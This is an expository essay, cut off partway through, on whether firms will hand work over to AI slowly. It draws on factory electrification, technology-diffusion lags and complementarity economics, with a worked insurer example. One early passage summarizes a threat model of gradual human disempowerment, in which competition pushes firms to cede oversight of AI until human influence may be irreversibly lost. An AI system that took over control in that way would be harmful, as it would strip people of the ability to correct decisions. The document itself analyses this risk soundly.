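# Diffusion lags and organizational change as reasons to expect a slow handover of firms to AI

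## What a handover to AI is, and the argument that it will take decades

Firms mostly began using artificial intelligence (AI) to help people with their work, by drafting, summarizing or suggesting. Some scholars expect that it will take decades for firms to go from this to being run by AI. Their main reason is the history of electricity, which arrived in factories long before it made them much more productive. One common explanation for the delay is that firms first had to reorganize the way they worked. If AI requires the same reorganization, firms may change slowly even if AI research advances rapidly. Other writers expect AI to do much of the reorganizing itself, in which case the change might not take as long as it did with electricity.

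### From drafting letters to setting the rules

In a handover, a firm's tasks and decisions pass from people aided by AI to AI systems that run the work with little human direction. In an insurer's claims department, for example, an employee called an adjuster at the start reads the file and decides whether to pay and how much. An AI system drafts the letter to the customer, and the adjuster corrects and signs it.

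Later the insurer lets the system decide routine claims, such as a cracked windscreen, a lost suitcase, or anything under $2,000 with a receipt. The system reads the file, approves or refuses the claim, and pays. People handle claims above the limit, hear complaints, and check a sample of the system's decisions. Later still, the system sets the rules. It chooses the limit and changes it when losses rise, and it decides what evidence customers must send and which claims look suspicious enough to investigate. Managers get a monthly report.

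The share of claims that AI decides is a poor measure of how far the handover has gone. With the limit at $2,000, the system might decide nine claims in ten while people still control the department, because they wrote the rule and can change it. Once the system writes the rules, people could have less control than before even if they handled half the claims by hand.

One insurer could go through all of this in a year without contradicting the forecast of a slow handover. That forecast covers the whole economy, including hospitals, builders and small family firms as well as the insurers most eager to adopt AI.

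The speed of a handover matters because people can still correct the process if they notice it in time. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's labor and judgment. They argue that competition will push firms to end that dependence, because a company that keeps strict human oversight would lose ground to one that cedes control. A slow handover gives the insurer, its regulator and its customers years to notice that decisions have drifted from what anyone wanted, while experienced adjusters are still there to take the work back. But the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe is itself gradual, and they argue that it could still end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence. One mechanism they describe is that firms stop training people for work they expect to automate,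 so skills start to decline before the jobs disappear.

### Terms from economics

A general-purpose technology has many uses, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Steam power and electricity are the usual examples. The economic historians David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, cite a more exact test by Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw. The technology must have wide scope for improvement, apply across a broad range of uses, be usable in many different products and processes, and strongly complement other technologies, including some that do not exist yet. The last feature matters most in arguments about delay, because value that depends on further inventions cannot be realized until they are made. David and Wright also worry that economists apply the label too freely, to inventions from the waterwheel to the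 laser, when history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

Adoption is the decision of one person or firm to use a technology, while diffusion is the technology's spread through an economy, including the changes in firms, norms and laws that its full use requires. Our insurer adopts AI the day it buys the letter-drafting software. Diffusion through the insurance industry also includes rewritten job descriptions, auditors who can examine a machine's decisions, and court rulings on who is liable for a wrongful refusal. In an interview with the publisher O'Reilly, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called this adaptation of whole industries the last and most time-consuming step.

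Total factor productivity is output relative to all measured inputs together, and economists use it as a gauge of technical and organizational progress. In the standard formula,

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, A is total factor productivity, and α is the weight of capital, often set at about 0.3. Suppose that in one year output grows by 5 percent, capital by 10 percent and hours of work not at all. The extra capital accounts for about 3 points of the growth (0.3 × 10), and a rise in total factor productivity accounts for the other 2. Economists don't observe A directly but infer it from what remains after they subtract the inputs they can count, so a change in A may come from a better machine, a better floor plan or a measurement error.

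### Three delays

People who ask how long AI will take often run three delays together:

- the time until a country or a firm uses the technology at all;
- the productivity lag, which is the time between the technology's first commercial use and a visible rise in output per unit of input;
- the time until the technology runs the work, which is the delay before handover.

Electricity shows how long the gap between a technology's arrival and its effects can be. New York had a commercial power station in 1882, but the surge in American factory productivity that David and Wright trace to electrification came only in the 1920s. Even then, electricity only powered the machines, and people still decided what to make with them.

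AI could change the order, because a firm can hand over decisions before any productivity gain appears. Suppose the claims department settles 200,000 claims a year at a cost of $10 million, most of it wages. The insurer gives the AI system authority over routine claims, and within months the system decides 70 percent of all claims. For the time being, the insurer keeps all its adjusters, who check the system's decisions, hear appeals and turn thirty years of scanned letters into records that software can read. The system costs another $1 million a year. The department still settles 200,000 claims, now for $11 million, so output per dollar has fallen by about 9 percent in the year when most decisions passed to AI. Managers might accept this because customers get their money faster, because a rival has done it, or because they hope to settle more claims with fewer people later.

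Productivity can also rise while people remain in charge. If AI drafting cuts the time per claim by a fifth, each adjuster settles a quarter more claims in an hour, and a person still makes every decision. So neither flat nor rising productivity proves whether people have handed over control.

### How long countries took to begin

Of the three delays, the time until first use has been measured most broadly. The standard source, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), uses data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. These include steamships, railways, telephones, electricity, cars, personal computers and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones.

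The 45 years rests on inferred starting dates. The two economists estimate when a country adopted a technology from the growth of its total use, such as the tonnage of a merchant fleet or the kilowatt-hours a country generates, because the detailed records needed to count how many potential users have adopted it seldom exist. In their model, a country that has just adopted a technology has few versions of it in operation, so each new version adds a lot and use climbs steeply. As versions accumulate, the curve flattens in proportion to the logarithm of the time since adoption. After allowing for national income, a curve that is still steep and bending therefore points to a recent start, and one that has nearly straightened points to an early start. For steam and motor ships, this method gives starting dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

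These dates come from a draft of the same paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), which reports the estimates in detail. The draft has enough data to estimate lags for 1,278 technology-country pairs. About a third of the estimates were unusable, mostly because they put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented. The remaining 836 have a mean lag of 47 years, slightly above the published figure, and a median of 35. Long lags for ships and railways raise the mean.

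| Technology | Year of invention | Mean lag, all countries (years) | Lag in the United States (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 25 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 |

The estimated lag for electricity in the United States is 20 years, even though the lag is counted from 1882, when the power station on Pearl Street in New York opened. This is because the lag runs to the starting date that best fits a country's whole later history of use, rather than to the date electricity was first used there.

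Technologies invented a decade later took 4.3 fewer years, on average, to reach countries. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so the speedup began long before the digital age. Comin and Hobijn note that the trend cannot continue forever. Starting from the internet, which took eight years, the delay would fall to zero for a technology invented in about 2002.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a more recent study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, applied a related method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The shortest lag was two years, for 4G mobile networks, though the 4G data count everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Solar power took 56 years, counting from the silicon cell of 1954, so later inventions do not always arrive quickly. The study also measured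 how heavily countries use a technology once they have it. Developing economies used these technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones, so a technology can arrive in a country and still be used much less than it could be.

These numbers measure how long countries, many of them poor, took to start using a technology, so they don't forecast how firms will hand over work to AI. An insurer whose AI drafts letters is already past this delay. The argument for a slow handover therefore depends on a long delay between AI drafting letters and AI making rules, and the evidence offered for that delay is the productivity lag.

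### The argument in five premises

The slow-handover argument holds that handover across the economy will take decades because firms must reorganize first. Its premises are these:

1. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to pay off.
2. The main cause of the delay was that firms had to reorganize before the technology could pay.
3. Reorganizing is a costly investment, and people make it at human speed.
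4. AI requires reorganizing of the same kind before it can run a firm's work.
5. AI will not itself greatly speed up the reorganizing.

To reorganize the claims department, for example, someone would have to write down the rules for paying claims that only senior adjusters know. The contracts with repair shops assume that a person will answer the phone. The firm promotes its junior adjusters to managers, so if it stops hiring juniors, it will need another way to find managers. A regulator may want a named person to answer for each refusal. People have to negotiate, retrain, wait for next year's budget and learn from what goes wrong, which is what "human speed" means in premise 3.

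Premises 1 and 2 are historical claims about the productivity lag, while the conclusion is about handover, and premise 4 connects the two. It has to be that a firm must reorganize before AI can run the work, not merely before AI can raise productivity, since the insurer above handed over most of its decisions while its productivity was falling. If premise 4 is false, AI could take over an adjuster's job much as a new recruit would, with a login and a week of instruction. Premise 5 is needed to infer the length of the delay from the past. Without it, the insurer might still have to reorganize completely, but the decades that factories needed would be no guide to how long the insurer will take.

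Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of a view of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. Their best-known opponents wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years and the rest of the economy follows soon after. The two groups disagree less about the near term than their reputations suggest. In a joint statement published in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both expected industries to hand over tasks slowly at first, as firms became convinced that the systems were reliable and built the workflows to use them. They expected the handover to stay slow until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, only faster and cheaper.

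In the fast scenario described in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI companies first use AI to speed up their own research. The resulting systems are vastly more capable and help remove the obstacles that hold everyone else back. If this is right, premise 5 is false, because AI would do much of the thinking and paperwork that reorganizing requires.

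## Why electric motors took forty years to raise factory productivity

The first two premises of the slow-handover argument are that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity, and that the delay came mainly because firms had to reorganize. Both rest largely on one case, the electrification of American factories. Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began to sell electric power, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. By then engineers had connected motors to machines in three ways, and only the last let factory owners put each machine where the work required it.

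### How power reached the machines

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the change from the journals and meetings of engineers of the time. In a factory of the 1870s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned a metal shaft, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts carried the motion from this line shaft to shorter shafts beside it, and from those down to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. More belts ran to the floors above through holes in the ceiling, which could let fire spread. The shafts turned from morning to night even if only one machine was working. When the engine or a line shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped.

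The first electric factories kept all of this and replaced only the engine, an arrangement called electric line-shaft drive. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500, through the mill's existing shafts. This let the mill run on water power from a dam upriver. Small workshops often saved money by running a motor on power bought from a central station, because a small steam engine burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal for each horsepower-hour, while a very large one might need only 1.5. In both cases the machines stayed in their old rows.

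In 1891 the mechanical engineer H. C. Spaulding proposed dividing machines into groups and giving each group its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first large factory to use this arrangement, called group drive, with 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in some 40 shops. Group drive let managers stop one department's motor while the rest of the plant worked, or run one department overtime without turning every shaft. They could also place machines for related operations together and point each shaft in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to drive with belts from one central shaft. Floors and walls no longer needed holes for belts, and many manufacturers paid less for fire insurance as a result.

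Unit drive gave each machine its own motor, usually mounted on the machine itself, so a broken motor stopped one machine instead of a department. Owners could now arrange machines in the order the product passed through them, and move one without disturbing the others. Without shafts overhead, cranes could carry heavy pieces across any part of the floor, and daylight could come in through the roof. The building could be lighter and cheaper because the roof no longer had to hold up tons of metal. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area.

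The drawback of unit drive was that each machine's own motor had to be strong enough for that machine's heaviest work, whereas a shared motor only had to meet the average demand of its group plus a margin. If ten machines each need up to 5 horsepower, but rarely at the same time, one 8-horsepower motor might drive the group, while ten separate motors would total 50 horsepower. Devine found that unit drive often took five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive and usually cost somewhat more to install.

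### Small savings on coal, larger gains in output

Factories gained little from cheaper power alone. Energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, and group drive typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal. A factory that spent $100,000 a year, including $3,000 on fuel, would have saved at most $750.

The reported gains in output were much larger. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized what manufacturers had told the technical societies. He reported that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 percent, and sometimes by more, without extra space, machines or workers. A 25 percent gain of this kind cuts the cost of labor, space and machinery per product by a fifth. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times the power of shafts and belts.

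These estimates came from factory owners who had just paid for new motors and had reasons to think well of them. The owners had also electrified early, perhaps because their kind of work had the most to gain. But even if only some of the estimates were right, individual factories were already making large gains by 1901, less than twenty years after the first factory motor and almost twenty years before the national surge. This changes how one should read premise 1, because much of the forty-year delay would then be the time other factories took to follow, rather than the time any one factory needed to make a motor pay.

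### What happened to manufacturing as a whole

The table's horsepower figures come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The productivity columns are indexes by the economist John Kendrick, which Devine reprints.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving machines | Steam engines driving machines directly (million horsepower) | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
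|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 4.8% | 8.0 | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 24.7% | 12.0 | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53.1% | 11.5 | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78.4% | 6.9 | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Output per hour rose by 12 percent from 1909 to 1919 and by 72 percent from 1919 to 1929. Total factor productivity accelerated even more sharply. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, put its growth in manufacturing at 0.2 percent a year in the first decade, or about 2 percent in total, and 5.3 percent a year in the second, or about 68 percent in total. From 1929 to 1937 its growth slowed to slightly under 2 percent a year.

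Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. The exception was transportation equipment, where growth had already been unusually high in the previous decade. David and Wright conclude that a common cause affected almost every kind of factory, as electricity did, and that separate inventions would not have produced such an even pattern. They also found that output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most.

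For premise 2, the motor shares are limited because they count every motor in a factory, including those that merely turned the old shafts. The 53 percent for 1919 therefore doesn't show how many factories had a new layout. Nobody ever surveyed layouts, so Devine inferred their spread from what engineers were still debating, whether toolmakers sold machines that could take a motor, and how widely electricity was available. Devine concluded that unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War.

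The horsepower figures support that date. Between 1899 and 1919, factories' power capacity grew slightly more slowly than their capital. In the 1920s, power capacity per unit of capital rose by 36 percent, as one would expect if owners were replacing shared motors with individual ones.

The date of the productivity surge is less certain. *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002) uses a statistical filter to separate the long-run trend in annual American labor productivity from booms and slumps. The trend began to speed up around 1906 and settled at a higher rate after about 1924. That puts the lag from Edison's first sales of power at about 24 years instead of nearly 40. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because labor productivity can rise when firms buy more machinery, an effect that total factor productivity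 removes. Premise 1 holds for electricity on either measure, but the lag of "decades" could be about two and a half decades or four.

### Paul David's explanation

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) that the dynamo, which generates electricity, had produced a similar puzzle at the start of the twentieth century. Manufacturers gained little while they fitted electric motors into factories designed for steam. The large gains came once they had rebuilt the factories around the motor, and David expected computers to bring similar gains once firms had reorganized their offices around them.

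David estimated that the growth of motor capacity accounted statistically for about half of the speedup in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. That is a large share for one variable, but the correlation cannot separate the effect of the motors from that of the new buildings, machines and managers that often came with them.

A decade later, David (2000) argued more fully in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that a new general-purpose technology needs new plant, skills, forms of organization, laws and habits of mind, and that putting these in place typically takes decades. David added that nothing guarantees a good result along the way, because firms also spend money on designs they later abandon. Most of the factory evidence, however, concerns buildings and machines, which are easier to count than skills, forms of organization,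 laws or habits of mind.

### Why owners waited

Ignorance of the better design explains only part of the delay. By 1904 most observers expected each large machine tool to have its own motor eventually, and one engineer, G. S. Dunn, predicted the same for even very small machines. Other engineers took much longer to agree about the small ones. Individual motors seemed to predominate in new installations by 1926, but F. H. Penney of General Electric still thought it difficult to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the operating conditions. A shared motor could make sense for a row of small machines that ran only occasionally. David uses the term "technological presbyopia" for seeing a technology's distant future clearly while missing the obstacles close by, and cites the electrical engineers of this period as an example.

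Some of those obstacles came from unfinished equipment rather than from factories' failure to reorganize. In 1901 toolmakers still built most machines to run from a belt, and attaching a motor to such a machine sometimes improved it only slightly. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their models. One engineer complained that there would be no lasting advance until tools and motors were designed for each other, and a 1928 textbook still described this as only a trend. The cheap, simple motors ran on alternating current and could not easily change speed, so they suited many factories only after those factories had moved to specialized machines that ran at nearly one speed.

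Electricity was also hard to get. In 1909 factories generated their own current for 64 percent of their motor capacity, so a manufacturer who wanted motors often had to pay for a power plant too. According to David and Wright, electrification gained real momentum in 1914–17, when the price of power from regional utilities fell substantially. Larger generating stations had cut costs, and state regulation had largely freed the utilities from the control of individual towns. By 1919 purchased power ran 57 percent of motor capacity.

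The price of electricity probably mattered less than this timing suggests. If energy was at most 3 percent of a factory's costs, even halving its price would have cut costs by at most 1.5 percent, which is small compared with a 20 percent gain in output. Access to electricity probably mattered more. Many small manufacturers had rented shaft power along with their floor space and could not afford their own generating plants, so the utilities brought them electricity for the first time.

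David and Wright's main explanation for the delay is that the old factories still worked. In a made-up example, an old mill produces cloth for $1.00 a yard, including 50 cents of wages. A new electric mill could produce it for 80 cents, including 35 cents of wages, but the owner would also need 25 cents a yard to repay the cost of construction. The owner has already paid for the old mill, so the choice is between $1.00 and $1.05 a yard, and the owner keeps the old mill running even though the new one would be cheaper to operate. Someone with no mill has to pay for a building either way and would probably choose the electric design.

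The steam column in the table fits this account. Between 1909 and 1919 manufacturers added 11 million horsepower of electric motors, but the capacity of steam engines that drove machines directly fell by only about half a million. Owners were mostly putting motors beside the old engines or into new plants. In the 1920s they retired 40 percent of the remaining steam capacity. A few factories never replaced their line shafts, and one shoe factory in Maine drove its shafts with electric motors until 1962.

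Then labor became expensive. In the decade before 1914, more than a million European immigrants arrived each year, but the war and then new laws cut off that supply. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier. In the example, if wages rise by 50 percent, the old mill's cost goes up to $1.25 a yard and the new mill's, including repayment, to just under $1.23, so the owner now has a reason to rebuild. Workers also changed jobs less often, and firms looked for literate people who could learn a succession of routines. By then, the expanding American high schools were producing large numbers of such people.

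The investment boom of the 1920s worked in the same direction, since an owner who can raise money easily needs less than 25 cents a yard to justify building. The boom also makes the decade harder to interpret, as do other changes that spread at the same time. Henry Ford openly promoted his assembly-line methods to other manufacturers, and large companies run by salaried managers became more common. David and Wright treat the assembly line as part of electrification, because power delivered by wire suited it better than power from a shaft. But a moving line would have raised output in some factories however it was powered.

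This evidence supports a narrower version of premise 2. The need for a new layout caused delay because putting a motor on the old shaft did not deliver the whole gain, so owners had to choose between an old building and a new one. But how long they waited depended largely on wages, credit, the supply of power and the condition of buildings they had already paid for. Those causes have little to do with premise 3, which concerns how quickly managers can plan or workers can learn.

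Installing unit drive did not raise productivity by itself, because somebody had to decide where the machines should go. Managers sometimes lacked the knowledge to do this, so the companies that sold them electricity did some of the reorganizing. In 1905, the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free, and its sales department used engineers to sell the whole service.

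A new power source does not always require factories to reorganize. When manufacturers switched from water power to steam before 1870, they kept the shafts, the belts and the general layout of the factory. They chose steam mostly because of its cost and because it was available in places and seasons that lacked water power. Steam was also a general-purpose technology, so the fact that AI is one does not show that it will require firms to reorganize, and Premise 4 needs evidence about AI itself.

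### Tractors without obstacles

Technologies can also spread slowly when nothing obstructs them. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), the economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri studied why American farmers took from 1910 to 1960 to replace horses with tractors. Their model leaves out the usual explanations for slow adoption, such as the time farmers need to learn about a new machine, and assumes that farmers use whatever mix of horses, tractors and labor is cheapest. Adoption in the model is still slow, because early tractors were poor and farm labor was cheap. It rises as tractors improve and wages go up.

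Much of the factory story can be explained in the same way. Around 1901 the machine tools were not ready, power was often unavailable and labor was cheap, so many owners who kept their shafts may have been making the right choice. The forty-year delay would then reflect how long unit drive took to become worth buying for the typical factory, and would be only weak evidence about how hard firms find it to change. The reports of 20 to 30 percent gains are some evidence against this view, since they suggest that the new system was already worth a lot to some factories, but the early adopters may have been the few for whom it already paid.

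If the pace of adoption depends on the technology's quality and on wages, an AI system that improves quickly and costs much less than a worker should spread quickly. If the pace depends on reorganizing the firm, a better system increases the eventual gain, but firms still have to reorganize first. The factory evidence cannot show which account is right, because in the 1920s motors had improved, wages had risen and owners were putting up new buildings, all at the same time.

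### Britain, Japan and Germany

Other countries electrified under different conditions, which helps to separate the causes. Britain had many small local power companies and was late to build large regional networks. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. David and Wright report that by the end of the 1930s, electric power had spread about as far through manufacturing in Britain as in the United States. They explain the quick catch-up by Britain's position as a follower, which let its firms copy a design that worked without repeating American mistakes.

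Japanese factories electrified even faster. By 1930 they had gone further than American factories in replacing other sources of power with electricity, although they relied entirely on borrowed technology. Japanese industry had relied on steam for a much shorter time. Many small weaving workshops switched from hand looms to power looms by buying an electric motor, and small match factories survived a price war in the 1920s by using German machines that small motors could drive. The contrast with America fits the explanation that old plants delayed electrification, since workshops that had never owned a steam engine didn't have to wait for one to wear out.

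Productivity growth in Japanese manufacturing rose from 2.2 percent a year in 1908–20 to 4.3 percent in the 1920s, then fell back to 2.2 percent. The pattern resembles the American one but is less abrupt. Older estimates, which do not adjust for changes in working hours, show slower growth in the 1920s than in the years before and after.

Comparing Britain with the United States also tests the wage explanation. Between 1913 and 1924, hourly wages in manufacturing rose about 4.5 percent a year relative to wholesale prices in both countries. Annual growth in total factor productivity then rose by about 5 percentage points in the United States, but in Britain it rose only from 0.6 percent before the war to 1.9 percent in 1924–37. Expensive labor alone evidently does not produce a surge like the American one. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more practice coping with high wages,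 and that American high schools suited the new factories better than Britain's declining apprenticeships did.

Ristuccia and Solomou doubt that Britain and Germany caught up quickly. In 1925 the two countries used about as much electricity per factory worker as the United States had in 1912, and by 1938 they had reached the American level of the early 1920s. They took 13 years to make a gain that had taken the United States about ten, and the gap did not close. For most of the period, an American factory worker had three times as much electricity as a British or German one.

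The two sides disagree mostly because they measure different things. A workshop whose only power source is one small motor is fully electrified but uses little electricity. Later adopters caught up quickly in the share of their machinery that ran on electricity, but slowly, if at all, in electric power per worker. A forecast that later adopters will move faster could therefore be right about the share and wrong about the power per worker.

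British labor productivity growth rose fairly soon after power became widely available, from 1.7 percent a year in 1924–29 to 2.5 percent in 1929–37, when the grid was completed and came into use. So a forty-year delay is not inherent to electric motors. In Germany, labor productivity grew quickly after 1925, but no faster than in two spurts before the war, and Ristuccia and Solomou found no lasting change in the trend. They blame the war, hyperinflation, the Depression and a heavily controlled economy, and conclude that electricity may have been necessary for a surge but was certainly not sufficient.

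### From dynamos to computers

David used adoption figures to support his comparison with computers. By the late 1980s, when people began to worry about the missing productivity gains, computers had spread through the American economy about as far as electrification had spread through its factories around 1900. Computers' share of business equipment was also growing at almost exactly the rate at which one type of factory motor, a rough sign of unit drive, had spread between 1899 and 1914. On this view, economists were looking for productivity gains from computers about twenty years too early.

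Many large companies first used personal computers as terminals for an existing mainframe, the central computer that held the company's records. Like the mill owners who attached a motor to the old shaft, they had added equipment without changing the routine. David and Wright argue that personal computers let individuals produce better-looking documents and more reports, but did little to change how groups worked together. They expected more from networks and from devices built for one task, such as the supermarket scanner, because these pushed firms to redesign the flow of work.

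They drew a cautious conclusion from the comparison, because two curves with the same slope may match by coincidence, without the same causes at work. They thought the history of the dynamo was a good reason not to write off computers after twenty disappointing years, but it didn't show that a surge had to come, and it couldn't be used to predict when one would come or what shape it would take. That would depend on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make, and on what people came to expect as a result.

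That warning applies at least as strongly to forecasts of forty years for AI. During those forty years, American manufacturers had steam engines that still ran well and, until 1914, plenty of cheap labor, and utilities did not yet reach many of them. Anyone who applies the forty-year figure to AI needs to identify what would hold firms back for as long today.

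## Why changes that pay only together are slow to make

Some changes pay only when a firm makes several at once. A firm that tries them one at a time loses money on each and gives up, even if the whole set would have been profitable. This could delay change whatever the price of labor or the age of a firm's machines, because the parts of a business depend on one another.

Economists call two changes complements when making one raises the gain from making the other. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, used this idea to explain why manufacturers were giving up mass production for flexible plants that made many products and responded quickly to the market. The manufacturers tended to introduce new equipment and new forms of organization together.

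### Two changes and four results

Suppose the owner of a factory has two yes-or-no decisions to make, whether to buy new machines and whether to reorganize the work. Let f(x, y) be the factory's yearly profit, where x is 1 if the machines are new and 0 if they are old, and y is 1 or 0 in the same way for the organization. The two changes are complements if

f(1,1) − f(0,1) ≥ f(1,0) − f(0,0).

The left side is what new machines add in a factory that has already reorganized, and the right side is what they add in one that has not. If the two sides are equal, the owner can decide whether to buy the machines separately from whether to reorganize.

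| Yearly profit | Old organization | New organization |
|---|---|---|
| Old machines | 100 | 90 |
| New machines | 95 | 130 |

In this example, new machines add 40 to profit in the reorganized factory (130 − 90) and subtract 5 in the old one (95 − 100), so the condition holds easily. An owner who tries the machines first sees profit fall to 95, and one who tries the new organization first sees it fall to 90. A careful owner would undo either change and return to 100, without learning that making both would raise profit to 130.

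An owner who knew that the full set of changes would bring 130 would put up with a year at 95 to get there. The temporary loss therefore stops the firm only if the owner doesn't know about the full set, the firm can't afford the loss, or the firm is divided into departments whose managers each answer for their own budget.

Complementarity alone doesn't stop firms from changing. If new machines alone raised profit to 105, new organization alone raised it to 102, and both together still gave 130, the changes would still be complementary, but an owner could make them one at a time and gain at each step. Electric motors were often closer to this case, since many small workshops saved money by using a motor to drive their old shafts. Anyone who uses complementarity to predict a long delay therefore has to show that the first steps lose money, or gain too little to prompt the next ones.

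Ordinary calculus finds the best choice by taking small steps that each raise profit. That doesn't work here because a factory can't adopt a tenth of a new layout, and because the example has two profit peaks, 100 and 130, where any single change lowers profit. Milgrom and Roberts used a method that requires neither smooth curves nor a single peak.

The search gets harder as the number of decisions grows, because each yes-or-no choice doubles the number of combinations. Ten choices give 1,024 combinations and 20 give more than a million. If the changes were independent, a firm could test 10 of them in 10 trials and keep the ones that worked. If each change's value depends on all the others, a firm that knew nothing in advance might have to try every combination, which for 10 choices would take 256 years at one trial every three months. No firm searches that blindly, because managers rule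 out most combinations by thinking about them, copy other firms, and hire people who have worked elsewhere. They may in time also use AI agents to search for better designs.

### Expensive changes and bottlenecks

A change can be expensive without being a complement to anything. Suppose the machines in the example cost an extra 20 a year in loan payments. Profit with the new machines falls by 20 whether or not the organization changes, so both sides of the condition fall by 20 and the difference between them stays at 45. The extra cost might stop the owner from buying the machines, but it doesn't affect whether the machines and the organization depend on each other.

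A lower price can still lead a stuck firm to change. If the machines cost 10 a year less, the firm would earn 105 instead of 95 from buying them alone. The owner would keep them, and could then reorganize and earn 140. The two changes would be as complementary as before, but the first would now be profitable on its own. A sharp fall in the price of AI could have the same effect in a firm where the loss from the first step is small.

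A bottleneck is one slow task that limits the output of a whole process. In an insurer's claims department, an AI system might draft 300 letters a day while the adjusters can check only 100, so the department sends 100. Faster drafting adds nothing, but hiring another adjuster helps even if nothing else changes. The manager can also see where the problem is, because unchecked letters pile up. In the factory example, no single improvement helps, and there is no backlog to show the owner what is missing.

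### One factory and a survey of many firms

Brynjolfsson, Renshaw and Van Alstyne (1997), in *The Matrix of Change*, described how a large medical products company they called MacroMed looked for changes that belonged together. Its senior managers wanted lower costs and more flexibility. A team listed the factory's existing practices and marked on a grid which ones supported each other and which conflicted. A second grid showed how hard it would be to move from the existing practices to the ones the managers wanted. The team also recorded how employees felt about each proposed change on a five-point scale.

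The grids revealed conflicts in how workers set up the machines, and MacroMed reorganized how it switched between products. Slow switching does little harm in a factory that makes the same thing for weeks, but it can cancel the benefit of flexible equipment, which comes from making small batches of many products. MacroMed then cut waste, employed fewer people, responded faster and stopped losing market share.

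This is one company's success, reported by the method's inventors, so it is weak evidence that the grids caused the improvement. It is more useful as an example of how managers avoid testing every combination of practices. Twenty practices have more than a million combinations but only 190 pairs, which a team can discuss in a few weeks. Looking only at pairs could miss changes that work only in groups of three or more.

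Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, looked for the same pattern across American firms. They studied three innovations: information technology, reorganized workplaces, and new products and services. They tested whether firms that had more of one innovation also demanded more of the others, and whether firms that combined them produced more than the separate effects would predict. That extra output corresponds to the difference of 45 in the factory example. They found complementarities among all three innovations in both kinds of test.

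In a 1999 version of the study, Bresnahan and colleagues explained that the reorganized workplaces gave line workers broader responsibilities and relied more on self-managing teams and decentralized decisions. Firms that used more information technology tended to have more skilled workers, as did firms organized this way. Managers in the survey believed that information technology had increased the skill their firms needed and given their workers more autonomy.

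Such surveys are hard to interpret because firms choose their own practices. A well-run firm may buy computers and set up teams for separate reasons, and then outproduce its rivals because it is well run. *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* (Athey and Stern, 1998) models firms whose costs and returns from each practice differ in hidden ways, and uses the model to work out what the common tests can establish. The same problem affects evidence about AI, such as the finding in *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) that better-managed British firms are more likely to use it.

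A survey that asks about only two or three practices can also miss most of what matters. Ennen and Richter (2009) reviewed the empirical research in *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts* and urged researchers to study many elements of an organization together. This is easier to do in a study of a single firm than in a survey.

### How AT&T replaced its operators

AT&T took decades to replace its telephone operators with machines. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, reconstructed the process from company archives, newspapers and census records. The case closely parallels a handover to AI because one firm passed one function from people to machines. However, the machines only connected calls and made no decisions about how to run the company.

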